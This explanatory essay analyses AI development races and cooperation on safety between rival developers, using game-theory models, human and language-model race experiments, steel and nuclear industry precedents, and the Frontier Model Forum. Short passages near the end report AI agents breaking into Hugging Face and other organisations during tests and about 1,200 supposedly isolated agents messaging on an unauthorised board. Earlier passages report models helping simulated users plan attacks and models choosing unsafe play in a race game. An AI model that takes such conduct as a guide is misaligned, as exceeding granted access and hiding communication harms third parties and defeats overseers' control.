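However, r includes only the developer's own losses. If an unsafe system can also harm people outside the race, rules may be worthwhile even when r is well below 33 per cent. Regulators would also need a fairly accurate estimate of r, which nobody has for advanced AI.

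*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han et al., 2022) suggests letting companies choose whether to promise safe development, and punishing only those that break their promise.

The payoffs above show why this could work. Suppose r is 50 per cent. Two companies that keep their promises get 0.5 each, while one that cheats gets 0.75, so any penalty above 0.25 deters cheating. A company whose rival refuses to promise can develop unsafely too and get 0.375, the same as without the scheme. If r is only 20 per cent, two unsafe companies get 0.6 each, so neither promises anything, and each avoids the loss of 0.1 that a compulsory rule would impose. The scheme depends on a penalty for cheating, and most of AI developers' own pledges do not include one.

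### Why a shared disaster might not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that companies would keep racing no matter how bad the possible disaster. He models two players that can each deploy artificial general intelligence first. If the system is safe, the leader takes a prize worth V. If it isn't, both players lose D. The leader also pays a cost I.

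Suppose I is 1, D is 10, the system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and the follower gets none of the prize. The leader then expects V/2 − 5 − 1, and the follower expects −5. The expected loss of 5 from a disaster appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out and leading is better whenever V is above 2.

But V must be above 12 for deploying to leave a player better off than if nobody deployed. When V is between 2 and 12, each player rushes to deploy a system that it expects to make it worse off, because it would lose even more if its rival deployed first. Tan calls this range the *suicide region*. If D rises to 100, the lower limit stays at 2 and the upper limit rises to 102, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

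Players deploy even sooner when they distrust each other's safety work. If a player thinks its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 45 per cent chance, it will deploy once V is above 1 instead of 2. Both players can hold this belief, although at least one of them must be wrong.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. He defends this by saying that he is describing a race already under way, in which rivals accelerate by default. In the terms of simpler games, each player is certain that it faces a committed defector.

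The result changes if the rival might hold back too. Let q be the probability that it will, and suppose that nobody gains or loses anything if neither deploys. A player that waits then has an expected payoff of −5(1 − q). If V is 5, deploying first is worth −3.5, so waiting is at least as good when q is 0.3 or more. If D is 100, q need only be 0.03. A worse disaster therefore makes restraint *easier* to justify if there is some chance that the rival will hold back too.

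Tan assumes that safety research makes a system less dangerous the longer it continues, but he compares leading and following at the same moment. If a player's restraint caused its rival to deploy a year later, the rival's system would be safer, and the expected losses would no longer cancel out.

Tan suggests two ways to close the suicide region. A regulator could make the leader post a deposit that it would forfeit if it deployed a system without independent certification. The deposit would have to be twice D, because the leader would otherwise ignore the other player's loss. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still help. The players could also agree to share the prize. With I = 1 and D = 10, the follower would need about 45 per cent of it.

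Tan thinks verification would help mainly at the start of a race. A leader that could see its rival was years behind would have time to be careful. But a rival that saw the leader nearing the finish might deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to win, so Tan recommends combining verification with prize-sharing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams that learn they are level may likewise take more risks.

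### Why self-interest might favour a pause

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pausing state that wins has none. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, where W is the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose C. As in the example with luck, σ determines how much a small advantage changes a state's chance of winning.

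When the states are equally capable, each pauses if C is at least as high as these limits:

| Luck (σ) | Winner's advantage (W) | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **0.2** | 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| **0.1** | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between these values they are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of "Trust". The cooperation threshold falls as C rises, from 79 per cent when C is 2 to 48 per cent when it is 3 and 20 per cent when it is 5. A government that thought a catastrophe would be five times as bad as winning is good would need only a one-in-five chance that its rival would pause.

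If one state has a large lead, only the leader may want to pause. Suppose the leader's capability advantage is 0.2 and C is 2, with the other numbers as in the first row. The leader then pauses and the laggard races, whatever the other does. The leader still wins 62 per cent of the time, so it accepts a higher chance of losing in return for a safe system when it wins.

The model leads to a different conclusion from Tan's because a state can reduce the danger on its own. In the model, a pausing state might still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. But a real moratorium would stop a state from developing superintelligence at all, so a rival that carried on would win. The limits in the last column would then be too low, because a state that paused alone would give up its chance of a safe win without preventing its rival's dangerous one.

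Roussel and colleagues describe σ partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the two states always wins in their formulas, so σ measures luck. Their 15 per cent risk figure is also uncertain because they based it on surveys of researchers, who were guessing about a technology that doesn't exist.

Roussel and colleagues argue that people's estimates of C are rising. They cite open letters, summits, new government institutes and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. This evidence shows that many people are worried, but not that any government thinks a catastrophe would be much worse than losing the race. A rival's view of C is part of its type, and a government that wanted others to pause would have a reason to exaggerate its fears.

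### People in an experimental race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a technology company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward by 1.5 steps and also earned more in that round. After each round, they could see each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

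The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that were level split them. But a winner, unlike a loser, risked a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, which was multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

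Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60 and 90 per cent risk groups, and they expected people to play more safely when the risk was higher. But from the second round on, people in both groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, and the difference was tiny (a standardised effect of −0.03). How much participants liked gambling, measured before the race, didn't predict their choices either.

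Players in the 10 per cent group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a small to moderate difference of about a third of a standard deviation from each of the other groups. However, the researchers added this group months after recruiting the others, and about 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality and other factors.

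The results that give the paper its title come from unplanned, exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's last move. In the fullest analysis, a player who had just played Safe had 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Such an increase would raise a 50 per cent chance to roughly 65 per cent.

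The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe play is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step behind multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and not significant in the version that left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the relationship was slightly reversed. In the type of analysis the researchers had originally planned, neither the opponent's move nor position quite reached significance.

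These analyses also explain only a small part of the variation in people's choices. A player's position depends on both sides' earlier choices, so the figures don't establish that falling behind caused anyone to take risks. The finding that players respond to their opponent's last move is more believable because it fits the conditional cooperation that many other experiments have found.

The smallest lead wins everything in this race, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so always playing Safe is never an equilibrium when players can respond to each other. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step and expects about 99 points, even in the 90 per cent group. Playing Safe throughout would give a tie and 59 points.

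In the 90 per cent group, a player can even do best by losing. Against an opponent who always plays Unsafe, a tit-for-tat player falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there, avoiding any setback, with an expected score of 16.6 points. A player who always plays Unsafe against the same opponent ties and can expect only 6.8. This result fits a private setback such as a costly recall, which a slower company would escape, but not the danger that Tan and Roussel and colleagues have in mind, which would also reach the loser.

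Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the race. When simulated players reliably copied whoever earned more, the model predicted that they would almost always choose Unsafe in the 10 and 60 per cent groups and almost never in the 90 per cent group. Real players' behaviour differed far less between groups. To match it, the researchers had to assume that players paid little attention to differences in earnings and often switched strategy at random.

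### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared these people with seven language models that played the same two-player race. The comparison used the first five rounds of play from 340 people and from 60 records for each model.

People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in those rounds. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. The researchers also sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. The people's records included all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

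GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its opponent's last move was a much weaker predictor of its choices. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each player's next choice from the state of the race. The opponent's last move had 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people, 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, which was closest to the people on this measure.

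A model playing against a copy of itself can appear to respond to its opponent's moves when it is not. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. Its copy did the same, so the opponent's last move predicted the model's next choice even if the model was responding only to the risk.

A sentence in the instructions could affect play more than any feature of the race. Five of the seven models also played under instructions that described their company's boss as anything from very cautious to very fond of risk. Going from the most cautious boss to the most risk-loving one raised the rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company could therefore make the same model race or hold back by changing its instructions, so a rival would learn little from how the model had behaved under another company's instructions.

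Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five copies of one model. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of rivals, as one might expect it to. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, so this is hardly a test of Armstrong and colleagues' result.

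It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. They did not give the seven main models the same test. Changing the code letters that stood for Safe and Unsafe also changed how Qwen played, though the game was identical.

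Neither study can show how likely a real developer is to hold back. The people were playing for about £2 against a stranger they would never meet again, and could not talk, sign an agreement or appeal to a regulator. Managers, investors and lawyers also shape a company's decision, and they may disagree about its goals. Above all, after each round every player saw exactly what its opponent had done. A developer often can't see whether its rival has skipped a test, so it may respond to a rumour of unsafe work, or fail to respond when the work really is unsafe.

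## Sharing safety work with competitors

A developer can share better safety tests with a rival even if it can't see whether the rival skips tests. Unlike delaying a product, sharing safety work can benefit the company that does it even if the rival gives nothing in return. Some accidents would hurt the whole industry, for example by leading governments to restrict everyone's products. A company gains by making such an accident less likely, even at a rival that will never cooperate.

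### When sharing pays

Suppose a company has a method that would lower its rival's chance of a serious accident by 0.5 percentage points. The accident would do the company 100 units of harm, so sharing the method has an expected gain of 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 units. If the company would lose 0.3 units of advantage by sharing, it should share the method whether or not it expects the rival to cooperate.

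If the method also speeds up the rival's work, sharing it might harm the company by 0.8. The company then loses 0.3 overall unless it gets something back. If the rival might respond by sharing a method worth 1, the company gains on average only if the chance of that is above 0.3.

The next table shows one company's payoffs if both have a method to share and receiving one is worth 1.

| | Rival shares | Rival doesn't share |
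|---|---|---|
| **Cost 0.3: share** | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| **Cost 0.3: don't share** | 1 | 0 |
| **Cost 0.8: share** | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| **Cost 0.8: don't share** | 1 | 0 |

At the lower cost, sharing is the dominant strategy. At the higher cost, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 0.7 if both share (R) and 0 if neither does (P). If only one shares, it gets −0.3 (S) and the other gets 1 (T). A company that moves first gains on average from sharing if the probability that its rival will reciprocate is above 0.3. This probability covers only research that the rival would share in response, because if the rival would publish all its safety research anyway, the company gets the 1 without sharing.

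The gain of 0.5 also depends on the rival using the method. A committed defector will probably adopt a method that is cheap and quick, but may ignore one that delays its release. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that the rival will use it, the expected gain falls to 0.25, which no longer outweighs a loss of 0.3. The rival might also take fewer precautions elsewhere, as companies in race models do when they trade safety for speed, which could leave it as dangerous as before but faster.

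The company's incentive to share safety work also depends on who would suffer from the accident the work could prevent. If a rival's chatbot insults its users, some of them may switch to the company's product, so the company has no selfish reason to help. It has much more reason to share a method for preventing a disaster that would affect everyone.

Even when sharing is worthwhile, a company may leave it to another company. Suppose two companies both have the method and a third needs it. Each gains 0.5 if the third company gets it, but only the one that shares loses the 0.3. If a company thinks the other will share with probability w, its expected gain from sharing is 0.5(1 − w). This is less than 0.3 when w is above 0.4, so the company then prefers to wait. Confidence that a rival will cooperate makes a company *less* likely to share here, the opposite of its effect in a stag hunt.

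### Why rivals talk to each other

A rival is more likely to return a favour if it can build on what it has received. In 2008 the economist Jeremy Stein modelled a conversation in which two competitors take turns offering ideas to cut their production costs. Each can improve on an idea only if it has heard it. When one company reveals an idea, the other has a probability p of improving on it and can pass the improvement back. They continue until one of them has nothing to add.

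Each new idea saves β times as much as the one before, where β is less than 1. The companies compete for a share θ of their customers and have the rest to themselves. On the customers they compete for, a company profits only from savings that its rival lacks, because competition forces both companies to pass on the savings they share as lower prices.

Suppose a company has just had an idea that saves 1 per customer:

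1. If it keeps the idea secret, it has an advantage over its rival worth θ, but the conversation ends.
2. If it shares the idea, it gives up that advantage. It can then expect further ideas worth pβ + (pβ)² + (pβ)³ and so on, which add up to pβ/(1 − pβ).
3. It profits from those further ideas only on the customers it has to itself, so they are worth (1 − θ)pβ/(1 − pβ).
4. Sharing is therefore at least as good as secrecy when (1 − θ)pβ/(1 − pβ) ≥ θ, which simplifies to pβ ≥ θ.

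If p is 0.5 and β is 0.95, two companies can talk honestly as long as they compete for no more than 47.5 per cent of their customers.

The result holds only if each company needs the rival's last idea to come up with its next one. Otherwise, honest conversation would break down, because either company could give the other a worthless idea and not be found out until the conversation was over. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player can see a defection and punish it in the next round.

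Stein also considered whether a company would repeat what it had learned to a third company. To start that conversation, it has to give away everything it has learned so far in the hope of getting one more idea. With the same p and β, and with θ at 0.1 for each pair of neighbours, a company passes on what it knows only if the earlier conversation produced six ideas or fewer, so the most developed ideas spread the least.

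In Stein's model, companies gain nothing when a rival does well. Developers do benefit when a rival's systems are safer, so they should find exchanges about safety easier to sustain than his condition implies. But the model suggests that they will find it easier to discuss an unsolved problem, such as strange behaviour that both have seen in their systems, than to hand over a finished tool. A rival may have something useful to add about the problem, but it can use the tool without offering anything in return.

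### Steel mills that traded secrets

Engineers in competing companies do exchange valuable information. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, Von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at 11 American steel firms, most of which ran minimills, plants that make steel from scrap. Ten of the firms routinely traded technical know-how, sometimes with direct rivals. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up its equipment.

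An engineer with a problem would call a contact at another firm, who would help if the information wasn't vital to his own firm and the caller seemed likely to be useful later. Nobody kept a tally of favors, but those who received help felt strongly that they should return it, and managers at two firms said that exchanges "must be reciprocal".

Von Hippel explains this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let v be the value of a piece of know-how to a firm whose rival has it too, and x the extra value of having it alone. If two firms each start with one piece, the payoffs are T = 2v + x, R = 2v, P = v + x and S = v. Both firms do better by sharing than by keeping their know-how secret if v is greater than x. With v = 3 and x = 1, each firm gets 6 if both share and 4 if neither does. With x = 4, each gets 6 if both share and 7 if neither does, so they would not want to trade even if they trusted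 each other.

Most know-how in the study probably had a low x, because a competent rival could have worked it out with some time and money. But x can change quickly. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally helped one another freely, stopped when a big government contract was coming up, and started again once somebody won it. AI developers might similarly share safety work in quiet periods and stop when a race becomes close, which could be when they need it most.

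This evidence is limited because von Hippel relied on managers' accounts of their own trading, and some of them tried to avoid trading with direct rivals. He included the eleventh firm, Quanex, because others had described it as unusual. Quanex made specialty steel, and it said that it had nothing to learn from the other firms and that secrecy was normal among its own competitors. Sharing can therefore be routine in one industry and rare in a closely related one.

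Engineers and their employers can also disagree about what to share with competitors. One steel minimill was earning an extra $140 a ton because no other minimill could roll a particular shape. Its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade meeting, and its sales staff were furious. Safety researchers at AI companies may likewise be more willing to share their work than the managers whose approval they need.

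### Nuclear operators with a shared liability

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and escaped serious damage. Operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania received no clear warning about the incident. In March 1979 they made the same mistake after a similar valve stuck open, and about half the reactor core melted.

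American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. It circulates reports of accidents and near misses, and sends teams, usually including staff from other operators, to inspect each plant. It keeps its ratings of plants confidential but shares them with the industry's chief executives, who can put pressure on a company that does badly.

Federal law gave the operators a direct financial interest in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident caused more damage than the plant's own insurance covered, the owners of every other large reactor had to contribute, up to $5 million per reactor at the time of Three Mile Island. Operators also feared that another serious accident could turn the public against all nuclear power. In the example above, if the harm from a rival's accident were 200 instead of 100, the gain from sharing would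 rise to 1. The company would then share even at a cost of 0.8, without expecting anything back.

Other conditions besides shared liability helped INPO succeed. Most operators in 1979 had regional monopolies, so a safer plant in another state took none of their customers. Von Hippel likewise found that electric utilities, which served different regions, shared know-how extensively. The operators also had a federal regulator that could close their plants. INPO has continued to work since some states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, so the lack of rivalry is probably not the whole explanation. But AI developers compete for the same customers worldwide, so they have more to lose by sharing.

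### When AI developers have reason to cooperate

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, lists five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. Each corresponds to the probability p that a rival will cooperate or to one of the four payoffs. The last column of this table applies them to sharing safety work.

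| Factor | In terms of the game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | p is high | Rivals have returned earlier favours |
| **Shared upside** | R is high | Customers buy more AI products when all of them are safer |
| **Low exposure** | S is not far below P | A shared test reveals little about how to build a better model |
| **Low advantage** | T is not far above R | A company gains little by taking methods and giving none |
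| **Shared downside** | P is low | One company's accident leads to restrictions on all |

All five make cooperation easier in a stag hunt, and also in a prisoner's dilemma if the companies meet repeatedly.

Askell and her colleagues also explain why ordinary business incentives don't reliably make developers careful. Customers who can't judge whether an AI system is safe won't pay more for a safer one. Many of the people a system harms may not be customers, and the worst accidents could cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Drug companies also want to be first, but regulation and lawsuits make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

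A company that is liable for its own accidents is more likely to use a safety method that a rival gives it. But if that company alone pays, its accidents cost its rivals less, so they have less reason to offer the method. The Price-Anderson Act kept some of both incentives by requiring each nuclear operator to insure its own plant and to contribute after a major accident elsewhere.

The paper's pessimistic analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. This may be wrong, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If AI advances very rapidly, however, companies may have fewer chances to deal with each other again, and so less reason to protect a reputation for returning favours.

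OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), which summarises the paper, lists four ways to improve the chances of cooperation: communicating risks and benefits, technical collaboration, increased transparency and incentives to meet standards. Technical collaboration is the closest of these to sharing safety work. Companies could start by sharing work that would help a rival avoid accidents without helping it build more capable models, where both S and T favour cooperation.

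### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main channel for private sharing between AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the industry supports. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most serious risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories:

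| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| **Vulnerabilities** | A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards |
| **Threats** | Signs that somebody is trying to steal or tamper with a model |
| **Capabilities of concern** | Evidence that a model could help somebody build a biological weapon |

Companies probably lose least by sharing information about vulnerabilities and threats. The same attackers may target several developers, and a company that warns the others reveals little about how it trains its models. Information about capabilities of concern is more sensitive, because a warning about what a model can do also reveals how advanced it is.

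The Forum limits what recipients may do with shared information. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards, testing models for dangerous abilities and preparing for incidents. A company may use the information to train a model, but only for safety purposes. If companies keep to these rules, sharing gives rivals less of a competitive advantage. But compliance would be hard to check, since an engineer who has learned how a rival's model works can't forget it when moving to other work.

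In February 2026, the Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer and more secure. It also planned to try sharing with frontier developers that were not members.

These are the Forum's own claims, and its reports don't show how much information each company gave or received. One member could be supplying most of it while the others mainly collect it. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment in an online discussion, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The comment also suggests that a company's lawyers and press officers might let researchers share a finding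 privately with other developers even when they would block its publication.

If companies want something in return for sharing, a private channel has another advantage over a public report, which anybody can read, because members can stop giving information to a company that never contributes. But a private channel leaves out developers whose accidents could be just as harmful. By the calculation at the start of this section, members should sometimes give a method to an outsider even if the outsider will give them nothing.

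### Testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for dangerous or deceptive behaviour. Each used tests it had developed for its own models, and each relaxed some of its external safety filters for the other's tests. They published their results on the same day in August.

Anthropic reported in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following the right instructions when a user's request conflicted with a developer's, but were generally less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On tests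 designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time.

Neither company therefore had to trust the other with much before getting something back. They also exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings, so each could correct errors that might have embarrassed it.

But the exercise covered only models that were already publicly available, which excluded GPT-5. Bowman and colleagues couldn't use tests that required access to a model's private reasoning, and they left out o3-pro, OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model, because it didn't work with their testing software. Neither company gave the other its training methods or unreleased models, which a competitor would have valued far more.

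The benefits were probably modest too. OpenAI said it was already working on most of the weaknesses that Anthropic's tests pointed to, though some of the unusual scenarios were new to it. Bowman and colleagues said the exercise had helped them improve their tests and shown them limitations in Anthropic's models. In the example's terms, each company gained little and gave up little. This shows that two close rivals can cooperate on safety, but not that either would share a method if doing so gave away part of its lead.

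### Incident reports in 2026

When a developer publishes an incident report, every rival can read it, whether or not they have anything to offer in return. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, and OpenAI published a technical report the following month. In a separate investigation, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. Any developer that runs many agents at once could use that finding to check its own systems.

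Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, two weeks after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI's lead, but both companies had other reasons to come forward. OpenAI could not have kept the Hugging Face incident quiet, because Hugging Face had announced it before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible. A company that hides a break-in also risks lawsuits and a worse scandal later. These disclosures are weak evidence that either company cooperates when its rivals do.

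Companies can also leave out details that would help attackers or competitors, as Anthropic did when it removed evidence from METR's assessment of its research. Readers then can't easily tell whether the missing details mattered for safety.

Reporting near misses would be better evidence of willingness to share, because outsiders often have no other way to learn of them. Near misses may also be more useful to learn from, as the incident at Davis-Besse could have been. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better than compulsory reports to a regulator, and warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties or lawsuits. Its members have an interest in lighter rules, but the warning is consistent with the example, in which any added disadvantage makes sharing less attractive.

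### What competition law allows

Under competition law, private conversations between rivals can be evidence of collusion. A company therefore faces less legal risk if it publishes a safety test on its website than if it discusses the test privately with competitors.

Sharing a test should still be easier to defend than a joint pause, which Felstead thought courts might treat as an agreement to limit output. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* similarly argues that companies can agree not to compete by cutting back on safety and still compete in research and development. But discussions of safety and of research and development can overlap. A company that tells its rivals it will delay its next model until March because the model could help build a weapon has shared both a safety warning and its release plans.

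In guidance on a related problem, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break competition law. They distinguished technical details, such as the signature of a virus, from prices and business plans. A law passed the following year exempted certain exchanges of this information between companies, but the exemption was set to expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. The 2014 guidance fits evidence that somebody is trying to steal a model fairly well, but it applies much less clearly to test results showing that a model could help make a biological weapon.

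In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In June 2026 Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, asked a congressional subcommittee for clearer rules on what security information companies could share under competition law and export controls (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure that members comply with competition law, but a company outside it would have to make its own. In the first example, sharing brings a net gain of only 0.2. If lawyers' fees and the risk of a lawsuit outweigh that gain, the company will keep the method to itself, even though sharing it would have made both companies safer.
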